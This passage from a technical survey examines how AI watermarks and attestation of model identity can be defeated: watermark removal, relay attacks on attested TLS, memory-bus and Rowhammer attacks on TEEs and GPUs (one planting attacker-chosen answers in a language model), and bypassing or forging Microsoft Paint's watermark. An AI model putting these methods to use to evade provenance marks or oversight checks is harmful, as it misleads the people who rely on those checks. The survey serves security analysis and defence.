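Christ and colleagues tested a simple attack on OPT-6.7B, an older open model, by adding more random noise to the biases. Another language model rated the quality of the text out of 100, and unmarked text scored about 60. Noise as strong as the watermark left detection above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With noise twice as strong and ε = 1, the quality score fell to zero, while the detector still flagged at least half of the texts. The damage to the text caused part of the remaining drop in detection, because the model repeated the same few words and left little for the detector to count.

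The guarantee is much weaker for short texts. For ε = 0.3, the researchers' bound on the share of missed texts is

exp(−0.3⁴ × T),

where T is the number of different tokens. With 100 different tokens, the bound is 44%, so the proof allows the detector to miss almost half of the marked texts. Most of the responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

The assumption about the attacker's knowledge also fails completely for the popular open models that normally lack these biases, as Gloaguen and colleagues noted. An attacker then knows that every original bias was zero and can delete the mark exactly. The proof for text also covers only attackers who change the biases. Christ and colleagues argue that other changes to the model could be turned into changes to the biases, but leave a formal proof to future work. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and it removed most of the mark in Gloaguen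 and colleagues' web-text test. The evidence that Bakshi and colleagues give for OpenStamp's robustness is experimental.

A watermark that nobody could remove from a model's weights would still be vulnerable to the random-walk attack, because an attacker can edit the model's output text without changing the model.

### Detection keys on devices

A phone that checks for watermarks offline needs a detection key. The phone's owner might extract the key, or repeatedly edit a text and recheck it until the phone no longer detects the watermark. Storing the key in a TEE prevents extraction but not repeated checks.

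Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, describe two further risks of an all-purpose key. A company allowed to check its published reports could also check employees' private drafts, and someone could scan a person's public posts to learn which topics they use AI for. Their scheme limits each key to certain kinds of output:

1. A classifier gives the output an attribute x, such as "medical".
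2. A master key K and the attribute determine a secret, s = F(K, x).
3. The software uses s to generate a code that looks like random bits, and the model uses this code in place of its usual random numbers.
4. The detector estimates those random numbers from the finished text and checks whether they fit the code.

A detection key can compute s only for the attributes its policy allows. For all other outputs, the key's holder can't tell marked text from unmarked text, even with a great deal of computation. For example, someone who extracts a key for medical texts from a phone can't use it on legal texts.

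The security proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, including that certain equations with random errors are hard to solve. It also requires that the model had enough choice of words and that an editor changed less than a fixed fraction of the text. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because a long random walk changes more of the text than that.

The classifier is the hardest part to get right. It must assign the same attribute to different answers to the same prompt, and small deliberate edits must almost never change that attribute. Real classifiers are often easy to fool with such edits, and a wrong attribute would make the detector use the wrong secret.

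Huang and colleagues don't try to stop people from misusing a key within its scope. The code also uses the same secret to write and read the mark, so a key holder could probably forge the mark on texts with a permitted attribute. A phone maker would still need a TEE to protect the key, but one compromised phone would do less damage.

### What the Tamarin proof of PAL*M takes for granted

Proofs can also cover the messages that establish a model's identity. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a program called Tamarin to check PAL*M, which signs hashes of the model, question and answer. Tamarin searches through all the ways an attacker could combine, repeat or change a protocol's messages. It treats encryption and signatures as perfect, so an attacker can't sign anything without the right key.

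The analysis confirmed that PAL*M meets its security goals against an attacker who controls the host and the whole network. The main goal is that a dishonest operator can't produce a false record. That result depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Intel's processor and TDX module isolate and measure the virtual machine correctly | The host could change the weights after measurement |
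| The H100 reports its own configuration correctly | An altered GPU could pass the check |
| Only the attestation system can use the signing key | Whoever has the key could sign a record for any model |
| The trusted authority supplies correct reference values | A dishonest program could pass as an approved one |

The threat model leaves out physical attacks such as tapping the memory wires and swapping the GPU. A proof about messages also doesn't check the program that produces them. If a programming error made PAL*M hash one copy of the weights and run another, the protocol could still be correct while the record was false.

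### Which software and which machine

A customer usually reaches a server over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In ordinary TLS, a certificate authority vouches for the server's name. In attestation, the chip vouches for its software. Sardar (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, writes the two statements as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

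certificate = sign(authority's key, server's name ‖ server's public key)

evidence = sign(attestation key, measurements ‖ temporary public key).

Attested TLS combines attestation and TLS in one connection. Some designs replace the certificate with attestation evidence, which leaves out the server's name. Two machines that run the same software have the same measurements, wherever they are and whoever owns them. An attacker can therefore redirect a customer to a different data centre, and the evidence will still pass verification. Sardar calls for keeping the ordinary certificate as well. Even then, the cloud provider is the only source of information about a machine's location.

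After such a diversion, the customer still gets the same model and watermark if the other machine is sound and runs the same measured program and weights. But the attacker can choose a machine they have broken into. One attestation key stolen from any machine the customer would accept is then enough to fake the evidence. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible, and proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it controls.

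*Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) tests two designs against 11 security goals with ProVerif, a program similar to Tamarin. The design that produces the evidence before the connection met four goals, and the one that produces it during the handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection, met five. Both failed to authenticate the server and to tie the evidence to the connection. All five proposed repairs fixed the authentication problem, but none tied the evidence to the key that encrypts the customer's data.

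### Relay attacks and seven ways to bind the evidence

That remaining gap allows a relay attack, in which the attacker passes genuine evidence from one connection to another:

1. The customer connects to the attacker and sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The attacker connects to the genuine server and forwards the nonce.
3. The genuine server returns signed evidence containing the nonce.
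4. The attacker passes this evidence to the customer.
5. The customer accepts it and sends data encrypted with a key that the attacker knows.

Adding the server's temporary public key to the evidence makes an attack harder, because the attacker then needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists seven values designers could put in the evidence. In a ProVerif analysis, all seven were insecure if the private key can leak.

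| What the evidence contains | Known users |
|---|---|
| Nonce from TLS itself | None listed |
| Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the customer's first message | None listed |
| Server's temporary public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium |
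| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard |

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) reports that Meta previously used only the TLS nonce, even after an extensive review by the security company Trail of Bits. The review didn't use formal methods.

Another combination wouldn't solve the problem because of the order of the messages. TLS calculates the key for the customer's data from all the messages up to and including the server's last handshake message. The server sends its evidence before that message, so the evidence can't contain anything that depends on the final key. At best, evidence sent during the handshake can be tied to an earlier key, which exists before the customer has authenticated the server.

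A successful relay lets the attacker answer with any model and leave out the watermark. A signed record of the answer, such as PAL*M's, could still expose the substitution, because the attacker couldn't get a valid record for a different answer. But the attacker would already have seen the customer's question. If a developer sent the decryption key for a model's weights over the relayed connection, the attacker could run the model elsewhere without its watermark.

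### CVE-2026-33697 and the proposed fixes

NVD, the public catalogue of security flaws, lists the relay finding in *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The flaw is in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in confidential virtual machines, and affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both Intel and AMD processors. No patch was available when the entry appeared in March 2026. In *TLS and TEEs*, the company behind Cocos AI acknowledged the limits of its design.

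Other developers responded over the following months. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project closed its code repository in July 2026, and the draft standard's writers withdrew it the next day. Edgeless Systems published a warning in July, and Privasys, another affected company, switched to a different method in September. Sardar and colleagues wrote in September that Meta's system and Contrast were still vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which Meta uses for WhatsApp. The article treats diversion and relay as one problem, but they need different fixes because a certificate for the machine's identity doesn't prevent a relay.

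The flaw's severity depends on how easily an attacker can steal the temporary private key. NVD says an attacker could steal it through physical access, side channels or attacks on the processor's speculative execution. *TEE Anchor* assumes theft requires a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues disagree, pointing out that poor random numbers could make the key predictable. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which sometimes returned insufficiently random values while reporting success. They haven't published their attack code, and they say they took no data from real systems.

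In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the fault is in one way of tying evidence to a connection, not in the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but the distinction is correct because the relay attack uses genuine evidence from a genuine chip. A customer who relies on that evidence to identify a model can still be deceived.

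The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has a working group on attestation, and IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* lists the group's charter as approved. An early draft of the charter called for formal analysis alongside the specification. The group is considering two main proposals. Sheffer (2026), in *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, keeps attestation in the handshake. Sardar and several co-authors propose that the customer first complete an ordinary handshake and then request evidence that includes a value derived from the finished connection. Under their proposal, the application has to wait for this evidence before it sends anything secret.

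In April 2026, Sardar, one of the people proposing this later attestation, listed no known attacks on it, which is weaker evidence than a proof of security. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a similar prototype, TLSLatch. TLSLatch ties the evidence to the current connection and still checks the server's certificate separately, without changes to the application or its TLS software. The test server used a processor from the Chinese company Hygon.

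## What attack experiments have broken

The proof of PAL*M assumes that only the attestation system can use the processor's signing key. In October 2025, researchers showed that an operator with physical access to a server could extract such a key with equipment costing under $1,000. Other teams have since altered software in GPU memory and identified the model another user was running on a shared GPU. How much each result matters to a customer depends mainly on who the attacker is and what they can access.

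### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the link between a server's processor and its memory. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory, so someone who taps the link should see only meaningless data. The team built an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and the board and exposes the traffic. They made it with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000.

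The weakness they exploited is that Intel's memory encryption is deterministic:

ciphertext = E(K, address, data).

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who can't decrypt a value directly can still recognise it when it appears there again. Chuang and colleagues also controlled the server's operating system, which let them steer chosen data onto the memory module they were watching. From the repeated ciphertexts, they recovered a key that Intel's attestation software uses to certify a machine's attestation keys.

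With that key, they could create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on any computer. The server was fully updated and had Intel's best trust status. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level, according to the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. The essay gives the attack time as about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes.

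Intel's 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, lists the 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. These include the processors in the B200 server that Asad and Grunseid used for their speed tests. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. That is a serious leak, but they don't report forging AMD's attestation.

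### How a genuine GPU report can support a false claim

The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without any TEE protection, including a front end for a language model. They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, without breaking a GPU.

This attack works because the GPU's report doesn't cover the model's weights or its answer. Only the CPU's attestation shows that the software linking the weights and the answer to the GPU is running, so an attacker who can forge that attestation doesn't need to run the software.

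An operator with a stolen key could forge PAL*M's record of an answer. The operator could answer with a small model, hash the real question and answer, enter the published hash of Llama-3.1-8B as the model, and add a valid token from a GPU elsewhere. The forged record would pass every check by the customer. Nobody has reported doing this to PAL*M, but it follows directly from what Chuang and colleagues achieved. The operator could just as easily forge measurements to claim falsely that the program that produced the answer adds a watermark.

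A forged attestation report can do lasting damage to watermarking if a key service accepts it. The service will release the decryption key for the weights, and perhaps the watermark keys too. Intel can revoke a stolen attestation key to stop new forgeries, but nobody can take back the decrypted weights, and the operator can keep running them without the watermark.

Recomputing a sample of answers would still expose the smaller model, since that check doesn't rely on attestation.

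### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks from a few weeks earlier used similar equipment on older DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, as TEE.fail did. It extracted keys from the memory traffic of SGX programs, as Underhill (2025) describes in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. According to the Ritual employee's essay, the attack cost under $1,000 and took under 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain, and received the secret that its protected machines share.

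Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a cheaper device and interfered with memory more actively. KU Leuven says the device cost less than 50 euros. It behaves like an ordinary part of the memory until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory". The attack works against both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on DDR4 systems.

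According to Intel (2025), WireTap only reads memory, while Battering RAM can read and write memory that SGX is supposed to protect. Write access is the more direct threat to a watermark. If the sampler runs on the processor, its settings and secret key are in the processor's memory, and an attacker who can change that memory could in principle switch the watermark off without forging any report.

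For current AI servers, TEE.fail is the more important result. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the attack works against the newest confidential virtual machines, which NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on to establish trust.

### Are physical attacks the chipmakers' problem?

Intel announced that it still considers attacks of this type outside its products' threat model. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

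The chipmakers' answer is reasonable when an AI company rents servers in a large cloud provider's data centre and worries about a rogue technician. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a running server and retrieve the data, and several people might notice. Courts and governments could attract less notice by ordering the provider to cooperate. The US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and a provider that receives one can't tell the customer.

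The answer is much weaker when the customer distrusts the company that runs the building. An inference company that owns its servers might want to pass off a small model as a large one, and the guards work for that company. Its main risk is that an employee will reveal the fraud. A thousand dollars of equipment costs little compared with what the company saves by running a smaller model for many customers.

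Owners can physically attack their home devices without having to get past guards. TDX and SEV-SNP are server technologies, and the TrustZone prototypes for phones don't encrypt memory. If a laptop's watermark depends on keeping a secret from the laptop's owner, a manufacturer's security guarantee that excludes physical attacks offers very little protection.

### Changing a protected machine through its start-up tables

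Some attacks need only software. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs for the operating system to run. The BadAML attack uses these programs to read and change the protected machine's private memory. Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential computing software, reproduced the attack end to end on a server with SEV-SNP.

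BadAML suits a dishonest operator, who controls the host and needs no access to the wires. A GPU in confidential mode takes commands from the confidential virtual machine, so someone who controls that machine's memory could change the model or the sampler after attestation. TDX can measure the ACPI tables if the provider configures it correctly, but the verifier must also know the right values. According to the Ritual employee's essay, Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for these tables.

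### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips. Rapidly reading some rows of memory cells can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip bits there. An attacker can therefore change data that their program has no permission to write, including a model's weights after they have been hashed.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics card. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, with its error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested, but a single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

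One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit format these models used, flipping the highest bit of a typical weight's exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by

2¹⁶ = 65,536.

A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311, and its effect spreads through the rest of the network.

*SBFA* (2025) reports that one flipped bit can also bring a language model's performance close to random guessing. *TFL* (2026) describes using fewer than 50 flips to make a model give the attacker's chosen answers to selected prompts while behaving largely as before on others. A customer would be unlikely to notice that change by testing the model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) also found that the drop in accuracy doesn't fully capture a flip's effects. Flipping the same bits in image-and-text models built on the language models cut accuracy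 by at least half in the configurations tested.

An attacker needs to find the most damaging bits and have a memory chip in which those bits can flip. GPUHammer produced only eight flips, which left few bits to choose from.

### From damaged weights to full control

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed much of that limitation. The attack changed the GPU's page tables, which control the memory each program can use, instead of flipping bits in the weights. An ordinary program could then read and write all the memory on an A6000. The attack leaked secret keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC library and a language model's weights, then took control of the host.

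They also changed one branch in the machine code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, while the code was in GPU memory. This cut the accuracy of several models from as much as 80% to zero without changing their weights. Rehashing the weights would not have revealed the attack, so a check on model identity also has to cover the kernels. An attacker with this much access could presumably disable a watermarking kernel too, although the researchers didn't test this.

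Both attacks assumed that ECC was off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud services that offered the affected cards with ECC off by default, probably because ECC takes about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised turning ECC on, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported.

That advice stopped being sufficient in August 2026. The ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but it may miss three. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. Across four models of card, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three flips.

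On an A6000 with ECC on, their program gained full control of the host. Preparation took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The error that ECC missed let the attack succeed even when the IOMMU, which limits the parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, was on. The researchers could also exploit errors that ECC detected, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped the program. That version worked only with the IOMMU off.

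| Hardware | Result in the GPUThor tests |
|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Many flips; control of the host shown on an A6000 with ECC on |
| RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, A2000–6000 Ada, L4, L40 and RTX 4090 | No flips |
| A30, with HBM2 memory | No flips |

Unlike the H100 and B200, the four vulnerable models don't have a confidential mode. The H100 and B200 also use high-bandwidth memory, and the only card with such memory in these tests was an A30. Its result is encouraging but is weak evidence about newer chips. GPUBreach interprets NVIDIA's notice as suggesting that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. Most ECC on newer server GPUs still corrects only one flipped bit and detects two.

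Confidential mode should also make Rowhammer harder because the attack requires a program running on the same GPU, and the host can't start one on a GPU that belongs to a confidential virtual machine. The attacker would first have to get code into that virtual machine. This reasoning fits the design, but none of the three studies tested it.

An operator with an ordinary GPU doesn't need Rowhammer, because the host can load other weights. Rowhammer attacks mainly threaten an honest operator whose customers share GPUs.

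### PAGE404 and a neighbour's model

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can divide one GPU into partitions that can be assigned to different customers. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that information leaks between these partitions on the GH200, which combines an Arm-based processor and a Hopper GPU in one module.

The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the host's memory and moves heavily used regions into GPU memory. All the partitions share the counters, and all the customers' programs share the driver that moves the data, so activity in one partition changes the timing in another. An ordinary program could use these delays to tell language models apart with about 90% accuracy or better. It could also estimate how many tokens a neighbour's model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

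Two cooperating programs could also use the counters to send about 8,500 bits per second between partitions. At that speed, a 256-bit watermark key would take

256 / 8,500 ≈ 0.03 seconds.

This would require a malicious program that already had the key, so it is mostly a reason to inspect the code inside a protected machine.

The timing in PAGE404 reveals activity rather than contents, as did the queue data that Gu and colleagues found exposed on the H100. It doesn't let anyone change a model or skip a watermark. It also can't replace a measurement of the weights, because two models with the same architecture could produce much the same timing.

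NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, describing it as coarse and saying that untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require customers to share NVLink. That seems right, since the shared counters and driver are enough. The tests used containers with a common driver, which provide weaker separation than confidential virtual machines. ECC doesn't stop the attack because it doesn't change any data.

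### Compromised server management

A server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administrators use to control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. A compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of servers.

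Eclypsium, which sells firmware security tools, says a backdoor in the controller of an NVIDIA DGX server could give an attacker control of the models on it and their results. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated how compromised AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. Both companies sell products for protecting such systems, so the demonstration is better evidence of how an attack could work than of how common the risk is.

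These are flaws in the server around the accelerator, so ECC on the GPU doesn't help. Confidential mode is designed to protect against a hostile host, so it should help as long as verifiers keep requesting fresh attestations.

### Memory encryption with integrity and freshness

TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM all exploit missing protections in the memory encryption of server processors. TechRadar's *Battering down the doors* identifies these as integrity, which detects altered data, and freshness, which detects old data that someone has put back. Intel's earlier design for PCs had stronger protection but covered no more than 512 MB of memory. Chipmakers gave up some of that protection to support up to 1 TB.

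A stronger design would add a counter n that changes with every write:

c = E(K, address, n, data) and t = MAC(K, address, n, c).

The same data would produce a different ciphertext c each time, which would prevent the matching used in WireTap and TEE.fail. The tag t would expose altered data, and an old counter would expose a replay. On a GPU, the tags could also detect Rowhammer flips. The counters and tags take up memory and slow every access, and the processor also has to protect the counters.

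Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't add this to existing processors with a microcode update. One temporary fix, quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, is to have software put a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data before encryption. That would halve the usable memory, which is acceptable for a few secret keys but hard to justify for a large model.

Other defenses against Rowhammer include ECC that can correct more errors and memory that counts how often a program opens each row. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

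### Tamper-evident enclosures

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a server, but only to a person who inspects the seal, and a distant customer has to trust that person. Nobody inspects the seal on a laptop at home.

Hardware security modules, which are small sealed computers for storing keys, can detect tampering. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argued that protecting a whole system from physical attack would need similar mechanisms. Building them into an AI server is much harder because the server needs cooling and replacement parts. Soldering the memory to the board would slow an attacker down, but other commenters pointed out that a probe could still clip onto the chips and that a remote verifier couldn't confirm the memory was soldered.

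The Trustless TEE Initiative is trying to solve the problem inside the chip. Its planned signing hardware would regenerate its key from tiny variations in the silicon rather than store it, and probing tends to destroy those variations. The project is due to take four years.

### Proof of location

Verifiers can also refuse machines outside known buildings. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects that rely on TEEs began checking a machine's location or accepting only listed processors. Intel has published a standard for this, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs the identity of each processor it controls. According to the Ritual employee's essay, Intel hadn't yet released the tools for it. In another scheme, Proof of Cloud, people visit every processor to confirm where it is.

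Physics offers evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's signature. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so a reply limits how far away a machine can be:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s.

A reply after 0.79 milliseconds means the machine is within 79 km of the measuring point. An operator can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) used 168 measuring points to place a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

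The operator could still relay the question to another machine at the right location. To counter this, Alpay and Alpay also measure a fingerprint of the GPU, based on how long its different parts take to reach memory. In their tests, the fingerprint stayed stable for six hours under full load and separated two different products perfectly, but they didn't test two cards of the same model. No hardware key signs the result, so an operator who controls the software might also replay recorded timings.

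Location evidence helps an AI company that trusts its cloud provider's guards, but it can't show which model is running. A dishonest operator would also pass the location check in its own data centre.

Using several operators makes a model's identity easier to check but its watermark harder to protect. If they all run the same prompt, one honest operator is enough to expose a substituted model, as long as the comparison allows for rounding differences. A watermark in the sampler depends on keeping the weights secret, and every additional operator that holds them could leak them.

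### Keys held in the accelerator

If NVIDIA's GPUs used their built-in keys to sign the model's answer together with measurements of the weights and kernels, an attacker would need more than a forged processor report. GuardAIn's NPU provides part of this protection by checking the kernels itself.

A data-centre GPU also has no memory socket where an attacker could insert an interposer. None of these experiments tried to open a GPU's package or extract its key, so they don't show whether an attacker could do either.

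The table gives the access, cost and result for each attack, with the remedy that fits it best.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost or time | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Memory modules and operating system of a DDR5 server | Under $1,000; about 15 minutes | Forged Intel attestation; keys taken from an AMD confidential virtual machine | New memory encryption; accepting only known machines; signing by the accelerator |
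| WireTap | Memory modules of a DDR4 server | Under $1,000; under 45 minutes | Forged SGX attestation | New memory encryption; accepting only known machines |
| Battering RAM | Brief access to a DDR4 server's board | About $50 | Altered or replayed protected memory | Integrity and freshness |
| BadAML | Control of the host's software | No special equipment | Private memory read and changed | Measuring the start-up tables |
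| GPUHammer | A program on a shared A6000, ECC off | No special equipment | Damaged weights | ECC |
| GPUBreach | A program on an A6000, ECC off | No special equipment | Altered GPU code, stolen weights, control of the host | ECC |
| GPUThor | A program on an A4000–A6000; control of the host shown on an A6000 | Four days' preparation, then under two minutes | Control of the host despite ECC | Stronger ECC; memory integrity checks |
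| PAGE404 | A program on another partition of a GH200 | No special equipment | Model type and prompt length revealed | Separate GPUs for untrusted customers |
| Compromised management controller | A flaw in the controller's firmware | Depends on the flaw | Lasting control of the server's software | Firmware updates; confidential mode with fresh attestation |

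## What products in use do

Companies that watermark AI content mostly rely on ordinary software or keep the model on servers that customers can't reach. Microsoft's Paint is a good test of the software approach because it can generate pictures on the NPU in a customer's laptop, where the customer controls the software and the hardware.

### How Paint marks a picture

Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, took apart the Windows version of Paint with reverse-engineering software and an AI coding agent. On a Copilot+ PC, making and saving a picture takes five steps:

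1. Paint sends the prompt and the chosen style to a Microsoft server, which checks whether the request is acceptable.
2. The server returns a revised prompt, an identifier for the request and a separate identifier for the watermark.
3. The NPU generates the picture with Stable Diffusion.
4. Paint runs safety checks on the picture and writes the watermark identifier into its pixels.
5. When the user saves the picture, Microsoft's servers sign a C2PA record and Paint attaches it to the file.

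The details of the server's reply come from CyberInsider. According to *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, a blog post that builds on Li's work, Paint uploads the picture for signing and saves the file only after it receives the signed record. So a picture "generated locally" still reaches Microsoft if the user saves it.

The watermark identifier is a GUID, a 16-byte number that is meant to be unique. Paint passes it to a function in a library called Watermarker.dll, which builds the message

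0x4c ‖ GUID ‖ (sum of the GUID's 16 bytes mod 256).

The first byte is always the same, and the last is a checksum that catches reading errors. The message is 144 bits long, and the function must fit every bit into the picture at least three times. In Li's test on a synthetic image, this changed more than 70% of the pixels, according to *Models on Device*.

The changes are still hard to see. Paint's C2PA record names the watermarking method as "invismark", and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *InvisMark*, had described a Microsoft method of that name. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 51 decibels, which for ordinary 8-bit colour means a typical error of

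255 × 10^(−51/20) ≈ 0.7

on a scale from 0 to 255. The shared name suggests that Paint uses some version of this method, but it doesn't establish that the two are the same.

Paint also has a visible watermark, a small Copilot logo, which users can turn off in the settings. That setting has no effect on the invisible one.

The GUID is new for each picture, so it doesn't directly identify a person or a laptop. Microsoft could link it to an account, since the feature requires users to sign in, but Li examined only the laptop's software and can't tell what Microsoft's databases hold. The GUID doesn't identify the model either, and it can't be evidence of which weights the NPU ran, because the server issues it before the NPU starts.

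### What protects the step on the laptop

The workflow that Li traced does not use a TEE or a hardware-held key on the laptop. Watermarker.dll is ordinary code in Paint's program folder, and the laptop's owner can in principle replace it with a version that reports success without changing the pixels. The owner could also copy the picture from memory before Paint watermarks it.

Paint's protection of its own models shows how little secrecy ordinary software provides. The application comes with four small model files, separate from the multi-gigabyte image generator, and Microsoft encrypted them by combining each byte with a repeating key:

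encrypted file = model ⊕ key, so encrypted file ⊕ key = model.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, an operation that undoes itself when applied twice with the same key. The key for one file was the text "Microsoft_2023", which was already publicly known. The other three shared a 4,096-character key, which Li found in another of Paint's libraries. Once decrypted, all four files opened as normal models. The longer key added no real protection, just as encryption had failed to protect most of the models in the phone apps that the THEMIS researchers examined.

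Using a different application may be an even easier way to avoid the watermark. In Li's trace, the Windows image generator returns the picture before Paint's own code adds the mark, so another program that calls the generator would have to add a mark itself. This fits Microsoft's guidance to developers, which recommends provenance metadata but lets an application save the picture without it.

The same design could allow forgery. The marking function takes a picture and 16 bytes, and the checksum involves no secret, so a program that could call the function might write any GUID into any picture. According to CyberInsider, Li found that Paint's C2PA record contains the same GUID as the pixels, so a valid GUID is easy to get. Someone could copy the GUID from an AI picture into a real photograph to make it look fake. This is an inference from how the function works. Microsoft might notice the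 duplicate GUID in its records.

The signature on the C2PA record is much better protected than the watermark. Microsoft keeps the private key on its servers, so taking apart a laptop won't reveal it. If the server also checked each uploaded picture for the right GUID before signing, a signed record would be good evidence that the picture was watermarked when it was signed. Whether Microsoft does this isn't publicly known. Even with that check, the owner could skip the signature and keep an unmarked picture.

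### Paint stops and Photos carries on

If the watermark fails, Paint treats the whole generation as a failure and returns no picture. Microsoft's Photos application uses the same watermarking library, but it logs an error and returns the picture anyway, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*.

Paint's rule is better for watermarking because an ordinary fault, such as a picture being too small to hold all 144 bits three times, can't silently produce an unmarked picture. But the rule is only a branch in Paint's code, so an owner who can change that code can make Paint behave like Photos.

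According to *Models on Device*, Photos writes the request's identifier into the picture's pixels, while Paint writes the separate watermark identifier. Paint then sends the previous request's identifier with the next prompt, which lets the server connect the two requests.

Microsoft's public documents state that local generation needs an internet connection, that its servers filter prompts, and that files carry C2PA records. *Models on Device* found no mention of the invisible mark in those about local generation, although Microsoft had announced invisible watermarks for Bing's cloud-generated images in 2023. The Register reported on 25 August 2026 that Microsoft hadn't answered its request for comment, and the company had made no statement by 30 August.

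### Apple's watermark

Apple (2026) announced in June that its Photos app would add Google's hidden SynthID watermark to pictures edited with Apple's AI features. Pictures from Image Playground, Apple's image generator, also get one. The features were due in the autumn with iOS 27 and Apple's other new operating systems.

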